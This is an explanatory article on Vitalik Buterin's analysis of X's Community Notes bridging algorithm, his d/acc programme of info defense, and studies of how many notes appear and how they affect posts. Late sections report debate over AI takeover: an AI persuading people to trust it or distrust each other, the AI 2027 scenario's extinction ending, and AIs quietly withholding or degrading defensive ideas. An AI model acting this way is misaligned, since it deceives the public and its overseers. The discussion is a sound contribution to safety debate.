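# Vitalik Buterin on Community Notes and info defense

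## How Community Notes chooses which notes to show, and what Buterin found in the algorithm

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach short corrections or missing context to posts that may mislead. Volunteers write the notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes the public sees beneath a post. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, published a long analysis of the algorithm, *What do I think about Community Notes?*, on 16 August 2023. Buterin has spent years on the design of voting and funding mechanisms, and he saw Community Notes as another mechanism for turning many people's judgments into a single public outcome.

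### From Birdwatch to a bridging rule

Twitter launched the system on 25 January 2021 as an American pilot called Birdwatch. Only about 1,000 users could take part (Dwoskin, 2021, *Twitter's Birdwatch pilot is an experiment in using crowdsourcing to police misinformation*). Keith Coleman, the Twitter vice president in charge, said publicly that the company was deliberately keeping the notes separate from Twitter until it trusted their quality (Reason, 2021). In the launch announcement, quoted in the Inquirer's *Twitter unveils 'community-driven' effort to fight misinformation*, Twitter said it eventually aimed to show notes on the tweets themselves once "a broad and diverse set of contributors" agreed.

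The pilot's first selection rule counted a note as helpful when 84% of its ratings were favourable, without measuring how diverse the raters were. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter's own team described the replacement, cites outside researchers who had found this rule open to coordinated abuse. The replacement is a bridging algorithm, a ranking method that favours what people who usually disagree both approve. The team had little data to build it on. After 45 weeks, 2,558 people had written 15,368 notes and 7,544 people had rated them. Twitter switched to the new method on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Elon Musk bought the company that October, and Birdwatch became Community Notes soon afterwards.

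To join Community Notes, a person needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes*). Newcomers start as raters, who mark notes helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can write notes only after enough of their ratings have matched the eventual verdict.

### "Crypto values" on a mainstream site

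Buterin called Community Notes the closest thing to "crypto values" that the mainstream world had produced, for two reasons. Anyone who meets the entry conditions can write and rate notes, so no panel of experts picks them. Anyone can also check the outcome without trusting X, by downloading the code and the ratings, running the program and comparing the result with what the site displays.

Buterin assessed Community Notes against credible neutrality, a standard he had set out in 2020. A mechanism is credibly neutral if it favours no one and everyone can see this from its design. His four rules of thumb were that the mechanism should not have particular people or outcomes written into it, its code should be open and its execution checkable, it should be simple, and it should not change too often. He found Community Notes surprisingly close to this ideal, but his reservations included a note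 that had disappeared from a Chinese government post and the complaint that too few notes appear.

Community Notes has a good record on openness. X publishes the source code and releases the notes, ratings and contributor data daily, and its help page invites anyone to audit them. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the system's base model to this public data. In one fit, their scores separated the notes X had published from those it had rejected almost perfectly (0.993 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But X keeps only its latest data release online. The release of 14 June 2026 gave them 212.9 million usable ratings and the release of 5 July only 55.7 million, so an auditor who didn't save the June file can no longer repeat the June calculation. Outsiders also can't change the code, which X develops in an internal repository and exports when it deploys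 an update.

The algorithm falls furthest short of Buterin's own standard on simplicity. Its core fits on one line, but the whole program ran to more than 6,000 lines of Python when he looked at it.

### The model

Imagine a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. A cell holds 1 if that rater found that note helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Nearly all cells are empty. Matrix factorization, a statistical method long familiar from film and shopping recommendations, explains the filled cells by a few numbers for each rater and each note. Here the formula is

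predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general level of ratings across the system. Buterin called it the public mood.
- i_u is the friendliness of rater u, meaning how readily that person marks notes helpful.
- i_n is the helpfulness score of note n, the part of its ratings that the other terms leave unexplained. This number decides whether X shows the note.
- f_u and f_n are what Buterin called polarity: the positions of the rater and the note on the main axis of disagreement. When both lie on the same side of zero their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. When they lie on opposite sides it predicts a worse one.

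The program has no labels for who is on the left or the right. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them together to minimize the sum of squared errors in reproducing the known ratings, plus a penalty for large values. The penalty, which is 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f, keeps a few ratings from producing extreme values. A note needs at least five ratings before it can receive a verdict, and a rater must submit at least ten before theirs count. A note qualifies for display if its i_n is at least 0.40.

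Much of the bridging comes from the gap between 0.15 and 0.03. In an invented example, μ is 0.2, every rater's friendliness is 0, and the raters form two camps at f_u = +1 and f_u = −1. With those values fixed, i_n and f_n for one note are the values that minimise the average squared error over its ratings plus 0.15·i_n² + 0.03·f_n².

| Invented note | Average rating | Helpfulness score i_n | Polarity f_n | Reaches 0.40? |
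|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of each equally large camp finds it helpful | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0 | yes |
| One camp loves it, the other rejects it; 90% of ratings come from the first | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 | no |
| Only one camp rates it, and unanimously finds it helpful | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.65 | no |

Notes with higher average ratings get lower scores. The unanimous note's ratings of 1 exceed the public mood by 0.8, which the model has to split between helpfulness (i_n) and polarity (f_n). Since every rater sits at +1, either would explain the ratings equally well, so the penalties alone determine the split. The penalty on polarity is a fifth of the penalty on helpfulness, so the total penalty is lowest when f_n is five times as large as i_n. If both penalties had been 0.15, the note would have scored 0.37, just too low to be shown. If the two penalties had been swapped, it would have scored 0.65 and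 been shown even though nobody from the other camp had rated it.

The structure of the formula mostly determines the helpfulness score, i_n, of the note that one camp loves and the other rejects. Without penalties, an exact fit requires i_n + f_n = 0.8 for the first camp and i_n − f_n = −0.2 for the second, so i_n = 0.3. That is the midpoint between the two camps' verdicts, and it stays there however many more ratings the first camp sends. The penalties then lower it to 0.24. The note that 70% of each camp likes has no polarity to account for its support, so its surplus of 0.5 over the public mood goes to helpfulness, and the penalties reduce it only to 0.43.

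Scoring by midpoint also lets a note pass without a majority on both sides. If each camp submits the same number of ratings, a note that everyone in one camp rates helpful needs the same rating from only about a third of the other. Andreou and Sirivianos, following X's code, add up the errors instead of averaging them, which changes the exact figures by weakening the penalties on heavily rated notes. At a hundred ratings apiece, the three scores would then be 0.50, 0.30 and 0.13, and only the same note would pass.

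### The rules around the model

Buterin described several additions to the algorithm as they stood in August 2023. The program repeated the fit many times, adding some invented extreme ratings each time, to get a range of scores for every note. The low end of that range had to be above 0.32. If many raters called a note unhelpful for the same reason, such as biased language or sources that did not support the text, the threshold for showing it rose from 0.40 to 0.50. A note already on display was removed only if its score fell 0.01 below the threshold it had met. Extra models could promote some notes that scored between 0.3 and 0.4.

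Most of this outline still applies, though the algorithm now has more layers. Bertani and colleagues still give 0.40 as the threshold in their account of the core model. In the 2026 pipeline, Andreou and Sirivianos list filters based on raters' tags, separate models for topics and for groups of users, and a gate that stops any note whose polarity reaches 0.5 in either direction. That gate would also stop both failed notes in the table above. X's documentation as of March 2025 describes a remnant of the repeated runs, the use of the upper end of a range of estimates when marking notes unhelpful. It also describes a delay that Buterin doesn't list, in which a qualifying note waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and up to 180 if a separate model predicts that it will lose its status. The figures of 0.32 and 0.50 are best read as the 2023 settings.

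### Buterin's simulation, and what happened to real raters

Buterin wrote a simplified version of the algorithm and ran it 100 times on invented votes. On average, good notes scored 0.30, neutral notes 0.09 and bad notes −0.15. Notes that received ratings as high as the good ones but divided voters more sharply scored 0.22, so polarization alone lowered their score by more than a quarter.

This test with invented votes is a useful check on the arithmetic. It shows that the formula gives lower scores to divisive notes when the data have the shape the formula assumes. None of the averages reaches 0.40, so only their order is meaningful. Invented votes also cannot show whether real disagreements fit on one line, or whether approval from both sides indicates that a note is true.

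Bertani and colleagues came closer to studying real behaviour by fitting the same model to ratings from the eight months before the switch of February 2022 and the seven months after it. Before the switch, the distribution of raters' polarities had two distinct peaks. Afterwards the peaks were less pronounced, even among people who had rated in both periods. The share of hostile links between raters and authors rose from 32% to 39%, but the hostility followed camp lines less closely. A measure of how cleanly people sorted into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

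It is uncertain whether the new rule caused the change, because the pool of raters doubled over the same months. The evidence that quality improved is even weaker. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 notes, and the later notes did better on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also drew those notes at random from both published and unpublished ones, so the test mostly measures the quality of what people wrote rather than what the algorithm selected.

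### An engineer's algorithm

Buterin's main complaint was that the algorithm is built in the style of an engineer rather than an economist. An economist's algorithm is fairly simple, has provable properties, and ideally comes with a limit on the damage a cheater can do. Engineers develop theirs by trial and error until it works in the conditions they have met, and Community Notes, with its pseudo-votes and adjusted thresholds, is of this kind. He thought such algorithms do the job, but his practical concern was that they offer less assurance when someone does something their makers didn't anticipate.

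Buterin contrasted the algorithm with a scheme of his own, pairwise-bounded quadratic funding. In ordinary quadratic funding, a sponsor's pool tops up private donations so that a project with many small donors receives more than one with a few large donors. The subsidy amounts to a payment for every pair of people who both support the project, and it grows with what they give. Two conspirators can therefore each donate a large sum to a fake project that returns the money, and keep the subsidy. To limit this, Buterin's scheme gives every pair of participants a fixed budget, M, which funds the subsidy whenever both back the same project. Pairs who agree about everything soon use up their budget, while pairs who seldom agree still have money left when they do. This is another form of bridging, and it ensures that a ring of conspirators can never extract more than M times the number of pairs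 among them. Ten conspirators form 45 pairs, so they can take at most 45M.

Comparing raters one pair at a time would work poorly for Community Notes because, as Buterin conceded, two typical raters have no note in common, so the comparison would reveal nothing about them. Later data support this. The 212.9 million ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos used fill roughly one in 12,000 cells of the table of raters and notes. The average rater in that table has rated about 200 notes, and two such raters choosing notes at random would have one in common about one time in sixty. Real raters concentrate on the same famous posts, so the true overlap is higher, but most pairs would still have no note in common.

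Matrix factorization handles sparse ratings by comparing people indirectly. Two people who never rated the same note can still end up near each other on the axis, because each has rated notes in common with other people, whose ratings overlap in turn. But since every score depends on many indirect estimates, there is no simple formula for the most that a few dishonest ratings can move one, and Buterin worried about that volatility. His objection seems right, but he had no alternative that could work with such sparse data.

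### Does the program find the main divide in any culture?

The designers never wrote "left" and "right" into the model, so Buterin suggested that the same program could discover whatever divides people in another culture and reward notes that bridge that divide. In a 2026 study cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared X's polarity values with independent scales of ideology in 13 countries and found that the values line up with left and right.

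Whether one axis is enough is a harder question. According to its documentation, X used only one to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this choice by hiding 2% of the ratings and measuring how well models with different numbers of axes predicted them. The typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings at random and fitted two axes again, the gain disappeared. The second axis therefore captures a real pattern, and with this much data, concern about overfitting no longer justifies leaving it out.

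The meaning of the extra axis is less certain. COVID and Ukraine notes sit at its far end, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies, official statistics and the established press. To check that the axis was more than a label for those two topics, they learned raters' positions from eight other topics, then predicted how the same people would rate COVID and Ukraine notes. Adding the new dimension improved these predictions more than the political axis had. But the new dimension learned from the other topics resembled their political axis about as much as their trust axis, and neither closely. The existence of a dimension beyond left and right therefore seems well supported. "Trust" is a reasonable guess at what it measures, though part of it may reflect region or language.

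Division along the trust axis has a large effect on publication. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divide people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also barely divided people on trust, and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos's two-axis model gave the second group helpfulness scores as low as the single-axis model did, so the present rule would hold those notes back under either model. But the single-axis model makes them look like notes with little appeal, when people at one end of the trust axis support them. Using that information would require a value judgment, because requiring agreement on both axes would publish fewer notes and accepting agreement on either would publish more.

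Comparing notes across languages tests Buterin's suggestion more directly. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by language, using script and accent marks as a rough guide, and compared how often X published notes in each. Notes with more ratings are more likely to be published, so they also calculated what share of each language's notes would be published if every language had the same distribution of ratings per note.

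| Notes in | Number of notes | Median ratings per note | Share published | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| French | 295,419 | 34 | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.7% | 13.5% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |

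The rule does not appear to treat small languages harshly. Greek notes fall behind mainly because they have too few raters, and once the comparison accounts for that, only Hindi stays below the general rate. X runs separate models for some groups of users, but none of the 149 published Greek notes was published because of one. In practice, X placed Greek notes on an axis derived from a worldwide pool of raters. On Andreou and Sirivianos's map, Greek notes divide people less than average along the political axis and considerably more along the other one, so X's axis may well miss what Greek raters mostly disagree about. Finding a culture's own main divide requires a model fitted mostly to that culture's ratings, and Greek has little data for this, with under 2,000 notes and a median of 19 ratings each.

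## The place of Community Notes in d/acc

Three months after analysing the algorithm, Buterin made Community Notes part of a much broader argument about technology. He published *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words, on 27 November in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted more enthusiasm for technology and for the markets that build it. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed.

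Buterin called his position d/acc, a variation on effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The d stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, ahead of those that help them attack, and he favours protection that no central authority has to run.

### Why better tools might mean less censorship

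Buterin thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. His example is Switzerland, which had very little central power but survived among stronger neighbours partly because of its mountains. The Eurasian steppe, open to any army, had the opposite kind of politics. Technology can also shift the balance between attack and defense.

Buterin also distrusts plans to save the world that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it well. That month, OpenAI's board had tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining why, and employees had threatened to quit en masse. He saw this as a warning against leaving such important decisions to five unaccountable people.

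Buterin's argument against central control of content starts from a failure at Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects around Ethereum. It had paid some of its largest sums to Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people spend a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, which is why even very democratic organizations often leave punishment to a board.

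Disputes over speech raise the same difficulty. Buterin's first answer is tolerance, because a free society has to accept some offensive people. Where tolerance is unrealistic, he would rather give the audience better tools than appoint a censor. The better the personal tools for blocking people, the browser tools for detecting scams and the collective tools for separating misinformation from truth, he wrote, "the less we have to fight over censorship."

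Community Notes suits this argument because a note leaves the post up. People who can't agree on deleting a post may still agree on a sentence of context beneath it. They can also fight over that sentence, and Buterin offered no evidence on how much conflict the tools remove. His claim is plausible mainly because the stakes are lower, since someone who loses an argument about a note has not been silenced.

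### Who is the attacker?

Buterin divided defensive technology into four kinds. Physical defense includes infrastructure that keeps working in a war, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected. Biological defense includes vaccines and clean indoor air. The other two are cyber defense and info defense. Both concern computers and information, and he distinguished them by how hard it is to agree, in principle, on who the attacker is.

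Cyber defense protects against attacks where any reasonable person can identify the culprit, such as breaking into a cryptocurrency wallet or flooding a website with traffic to bring it down. Info defense covers cases where reasonable people may disagree about who is attacking whom. For example, some Bitcoin devotees will say that Ethereum is a scam and Buterin a scammer. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Buterin listed scams, misinformation, deepfakes and fraud as the info defense threats he had in mind, and added that the distinction between the two kinds of defense might be unique to him.

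In the interview he also said that an info defense tool fits d/acc if it works without assuming an authority that knows what is true and imposes its view on everyone else. He thought the threats were real and needed an answer, but that the traditional answer assumes such an authority.

A bridging algorithm is a natural candidate because it doesn't need anyone to settle who the attacker is. It only has to find statements that people on both sides accept. Buterin's example was a post in which the novelist Stephen King said that over 1,000 people a day were dying of COVID. As Buterin remembered it, the note pointed out that the figure was for a month. The correction suited people who think the danger is exaggerated better than people who want stricter precautions, but both groups rated it well because it was factual, and they could still disagree about COVID policy.

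### Notes, markets and wallets

Community Notes is the first example in the essay's passage on info defense, and Buterin called himself "a huge fan" of it. He credited it with helping users identify truths and falsehoods in other people's posts. That claims somewhat more than the algorithm measures, which is whether people who usually disagree both approve of a note.

Prediction markets come next. People bet on future events in them, and the prices can be read as probabilities. A price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of roughly 60%. Buterin valued these markets because people can use them to judge what a piece of news means before the outcome is clear. During the OpenAI crisis, he found a market on Altman's future more useful than the stream of separate revelations, because its price reflected their likely consequences hour by hour.

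A market also has a check that Community Notes lacks, because people who bet wrongly lose money once the outcome is known. But this works only for questions that will have a clear answer, so a real photograph with a false caption usually needs a note. Buterin acknowledged that few people trade on anything except the most prominent events, and suggested that AIs could trade in the less active markets.

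He has kept defending prediction markets since. In late 2025 he wrote that he had sometimes read a frightening headline, checked the prices on Polymarket, a large one, and felt calmer. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets beat social media for truth seeking* also reports a critic's reply that such markets could reward people for committing violence to influence an outcome. This is a serious objection to markets on attacks or deaths, but it doesn't apply to Community Notes because its raters don't bet on outcomes.

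The last example is a wallet that warns its owner before a dangerous transaction. MetaMask, a popular Ethereum wallet, already blocked sites on a list of known scams. Buterin wanted wallets to also help people understand what they are signing. He wanted this protection built in because many people who need it would not install a separate tool. He called this an intermediate case, which makes his test more a scale than a strict division. In his view, judging whether something is a scam is less subjective than judging a political controversy but more subjective than judging whether someone is a hacker.

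Buterin thinks info defense has to be collective because it is subjective. A computer can check a digital signature by calculation, but it can't calculate whether an investment scheme is a deceptive Ponzi, so info defense software has to draw on the judgment of a large and sophisticated group of people.

Buterin's most ambitious suggestion for Community Notes was that something like it could be built into web browsers and cover the whole internet, not just social media. A reader could then see a correction on a news site or a company's sales page even if the owner hadn't agreed to host one.

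Buterin made the proposal in one sentence and didn't say who would run the system or choose its raters. Getting enough ratings looks like the hardest part. Even on X, Greek notes have too few raters, and most web pages have far fewer readers than a widely shared post. A browser system might do better to start with heavily visited pages, though that would leave most of the web uncovered.

The info defense passage contains nothing about AI propaganda or AI persuasion. Its only mention of AI as a technology is the suggestion that AIs could be players in prediction markets.

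### Is it really defense?

Buterin admitted that he could "be justifiably accused of shoehorning" by describing some of these tools as defense, because they help well-meaning people reach agreement rather than protect them from badly-intentioned people.

His example was Polis (pol.is), which is older than Community Notes and uses a similar algorithm to find points on which a community's factions agree. He thought such tools could help communities make contentious decisions without opaque leaders, and called this "democracy acceleration" instead of defense. Ethereum had faced such decisions in 2016 and 2017, when it used a tool called Carbonvote to gauge opinion on disputed changes. Carbonvote weighted votes by how much of the currency people held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the results.

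He gave a fuller answer in his January 2025 follow-up essay, *d/acc*. There he added a third dimension to his chart of technologies, running from helping people survive to helping them thrive, and argued that closely related ideas tend to serve both purposes. Community Notes is built for a highly adversarial environment and Polis for a reasonably cooperative one, while prediction markets are useful in either.

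This is a good answer to the charge of shoehorning, at least for Community Notes, which has to work among people trying to deceive others or manipulate the ratings. It also gives "defense" a stricter meaning, because a method that finds common ground among people acting in good faith must also be shown to do so when some of them cheat.

### From misleading posts to persuasive AI

Buterin connected info defense with AI in the 80,000 Hours interview. Wiblin suggested that AI might favour defenders when machines attack machines, because software can be patched, but favour attackers when machines target people, who cannot be patched. Buterin replied that people need protective machines built into the interface they use to interact with the world. He compared such a program to a defense lawyer. He said that an application has its own interests and may try to exploit its users, so they need someone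 else whose business depends on keeping them satisfied over the long term.

Buterin later combined this idea with the browser proposal. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Lauds Relevance Of Community Notes, Here's All* reports that he hoped browsers with built-in Community Notes could become an "internet defense lawyer" that serves the user's values, and that he praised early steps by the browser Brave.

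The programme had attracted a wider circle by 14 November 2024, when Ethereum's developer conference held a d/acc day. Devcon (2024) listed "public epistemics", the ways a society works out what is true, among its topics, alongside biological defense, neurotechnology and computer security. Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team gave a ten-minute talk. In its summary, *Community Notes* (Baxter, 2024) says the system "aims to be credibly neutral", which is also Buterin's standard. Buterin gave a talk too, and closed the day with the economists Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, and Eli Dourado. He later wrote that people from very different fields had taken a real interest in each other's work.

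In the same essay, he directly explained for the first time how info defense relates to an AI takeover. He listed three ways an AI might take control and a defense against each. It could hack computers (cyber defense), create a plague (biological defense), or convince people "either to trust it, or to distrust each other" (info defense).

He developed the third case in July 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes superhuman AI arriving by 2027 and, in its worse ending, killing nearly everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepted the fast timetable for the sake of argument and asked why only the attacker should benefit from it. To protect people from an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, he proposed a less monolithic information ecosystem, in which no single platform reaches everybody, and a personal AI that runs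 on the user's own device and is loyal to that user. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly less capable AI. As an early example, he cited Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone for suspect links and rumours.

Community Notes does not appear in that reply. In 2023 Buterin had based info defense on the judgment of a large group, but by 2025 he had given much of that role to a personal assistant. The two could be combined if the assistant consulted notes and market prices. But a fragmented internet would make it harder for a system like Community Notes to work, because it scatters the raters whose overlapping judgments the algorithm needs.

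In January 2026 Buterin turned to decentralized social media, where different applications can present the same posts under different rules. The move fits a reservation in his 2023 analysis. Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes* reported his point that users who disagree with how Community Notes works cannot view the same content through a different algorithm. At the time he thought it was still the closest that very large applications would come within a couple of years.

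### Would it help against superintelligent AI?

After setting out his defensive programme in 2023, Buterin wrote that it "does not yet address the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. For that problem, he separately proposed building AI that extends human thinking and, eventually, connecting minds and machines directly.

AI safety researchers argued that defensive tools may be excellent if strong AI is fifty years away, but not if it is five. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received. In the interview he replied that he gave some weight to timelines of five, fifty and five hundred years, and that anyone who wants more time needs something to do with it. In the follow-up essay he added two emergency measures: legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that was not enough, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or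 two. He regarded both as stopgaps and defensive technology as the lasting protection.

Another objection, which Wiblin quoted, came from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai argued that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a single technology that strongly favours attackers could be enough for catastrophe. Buterin answered that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak ones in another. His answer seems least convincing when the weak defenses are those against persuasion. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin himself made the other defenses conditional on the hostile AI not controlling information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. If info defense fails that way, good air filters and secure software won't compensate, because people may never install them.

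In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) doubted that the protection Buterin wanted would exist in time, pointing out that in the scenario's worse ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added in the discussion below the post that the defensive tools would come from AIs, and that the best of these would be allied against humanity and could supply poor versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, asked for present-day evidence. He wanted to know where the AI was that could talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

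Tom Davidson was more hopeful. Employees could ask the company's AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and compare its list with one from human experts. If the AI left a good idea off its list, that would be a warning that it was holding back. Kokotajlo thought people would struggle to agree that such an omission proved bad intent, but he accepted that slower progress would leave more room for defense.

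Buterin conceded that universal adoption would be very difficult on the scenario's timetable. He suggested starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who would make the crucial decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. This is more achievable, but it protects the public only through the judgment of a small group.

Community Notes partly avoids the problem of loyalty, because human raters decide which notes appear even when an AI has written them. But those raters see the same online content as everyone else, and an AI that can persuade people on both sides of a divide could win the agreement that a bridging algorithm rewards.

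## Whether a system that shows so few notes corrects enough

A more familiar worry about Community Notes is that raters never agree. On the most divisive subjects, rival camps often disagree about the facts themselves, so one camp can keep an accurate note hidden by rating it unhelpful. Notes that do pass often appear after most of the audience has seen the post. Critics conclude that the system works on scams and miracle cures but fails on claims of stolen elections, where a correction matters more.

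For *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, searched for notes written between 1 January and 25 August 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" or "voting". They kept posts whose notes had more than 150 ratings in total, and from those selected 283 posts in English about US elections that independent fact-checkers had contradicted. Of these, 209 (74%) had an accurate proposed note but displayed no note, and they had 2.2 billion views between them.

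People often repeat the 74% figure as a share of accurate notes, but the researchers counted posts. Only 20 of the 283 posts displayed a note, which leaves 54 that neither displayed a note nor counted toward the 74%. If those 54 had no accurate note and the 20 displayed notes were accurate, then 91% of the posts with an accurate note did not display it. But the sample contains only heavily rated posts on one bitterly contested subject, so neither figure describes Community Notes in general.

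The 20 posts that did display a note illustrate the complaint about delay. They got 50 million views, and their notes got under 4 million. One post claimed that Joe Biden was having a medical emergency on Air Force One. Its note appeared nearly 16 hours later and got 661,100 views, while the post got 23.3 million.

### Ten misleading posts for one unfair note

Buterin had considered this criticism in 2023. He found the issue difficult, but decided that it was better to leave ten misleading posts without notes than to put an unfair note on one post. He compared this to the principle of the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Buterin thought that a system meant to earn the respect of rival camps, like a court, must err far more often by failing to act than by acting wrongly.

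He also said that professional fact-checkers had for years been willing to say that one side lied more than the other, and that this had led to widespread distrust of fact-checking. He thought it risky to ignore that distrust and rely entirely on the experts' better knowledge, and he wanted at least one major institution to try another approach.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) cites survey results in which 70% of Republicans and half of all US adults considered fact-checkers biased. There is some evidence that people trust notes more. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people, whatever their politics, trusted notes more than misinformation flags that gave no explanation. Part of that advantage may come from the explanation rather than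 from the crowd.

Buterin also argued that notes don't have to catch most misinformation. Even if under 1% of misleading posts got one, he thought, notes would be very valuable as education, because they remind readers that other perspectives exist, that a convincing post can be quite wrong, and that a basic search is often enough to find out. Prediction markets and organizations with expert staff could help cover what notes miss.

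Taken literally, the ten-to-one ratio sets a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a note is fair, and suppose an unfair note does ten times the harm of a missing correction. The expected harm is then 10 × (1 − p) if X shows the note and p if X withholds it, so X should show the note whenever p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

The algorithm measures agreement rather than that probability, though, and a note can be almost certainly true without the camps agreeing on it. Courts also try to exclude jurors with a stake in the verdict, while Community Notes needs votes from committed partisans. Blackstone's principle therefore justifies requiring high accuracy better than it justifies requiring agreement between camps. Buterin's argument about respect does justify requiring agreement, because the system could lose a camp's trust by showing a correct note that the camp overwhelmingly rejects.

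Notes certainly need to pass some bar before they are shown. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated MSNBC's video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The note never passed, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim. As for quality, CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports on a review of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, found that the notes generally corrected false posts accurately.

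### How much gets through

In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues tabulated the 1.85 million notes in X's data up to January 2025. X had classed 7.9% as helpful and 4.0% as not helpful, and the other 88.1% remained undecided. Raters chose "helpful" in 59.7% of individual ratings, so harsh rating alone does not explain why so few notes were classed as helpful.

An undecided note isn't necessarily a suppressed correction. Some compete with other notes on the same post, and some argue that the post is accurate, a kind of note X never displays. The display rate is higher when counted by post instead of by note. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note in the spring of 2023, and 16.9% of them eventually displayed one.

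All these figures leave out misleading posts that nobody wrote a note about. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, came closer to covering such posts by collecting 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to fact-check in January and February 2026. By October, contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of these posts and X had displayed one on 3.3%, even though AI programs were already writing notes too.

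The 3.3% does not measure coverage of misleading posts, because Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. Grok judged about 9,250 posts false, and only 968 posts displayed a note, so coverage would be at most roughly 10%, even if all those notes were on posts Grok judged false. This limit depends on Grok's judgment, and the sample leaves out posts deleted before August, which may have included more with notes. Buterin's figure of under 1% could still be right across all misleading posts, including those too obscure for anyone to question.

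Volunteers also choose what to write about. Poynter (2024) looked at notes around that year's US election and found that the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial. Many checkable claims had no notes, including hundreds shared in X's Election Integrity Community.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on politics and health were more likely to do so. Some of these removals presumably corrected mistakes. Still, divisive subjects seem to lose some notes because raters never agree and others because their agreement doesn't last.

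### What a note does to a post, and to misinformation

Once a note appears, people share the post much less. Chuai and colleagues compared posts that displayed notes with similar posts that did not, before and after the notes appeared. They estimated that a note reduced reposts over the following hours by 62% and doubled the odds of the author deleting the post.

*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) tests whether notes lead to deletions by comparing posts whose notes scored close to the 0.40 threshold for display. Authors deleted 15.8% of posts whose note scored just above it and 8.6% of those whose note scored just below. The notes scored almost the same, so displaying them probably made most of the difference.

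But posts spread faster than notes appear. In Chuai and colleagues' data, a post that eventually displayed a note had typically received half of its first 36 hours' reposts after 6.25 hours, while the median note appeared after 18.1 hours. The average was higher, at 61.4 hours, because some notes come very late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar average of 65.7 hours.

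Slaughter and colleagues measured how much this delay matters. For each post with a displayed note, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other posts that had spread in the same way up to that moment but never displayed a note. The control's later growth estimates what would have happened without the note. On average, notes reduced reposts by 46.1% from the time they appeared, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life. Views fell by 13.5% and 5.5%. They also divided the posts into four groups by speed:

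| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in reposts over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

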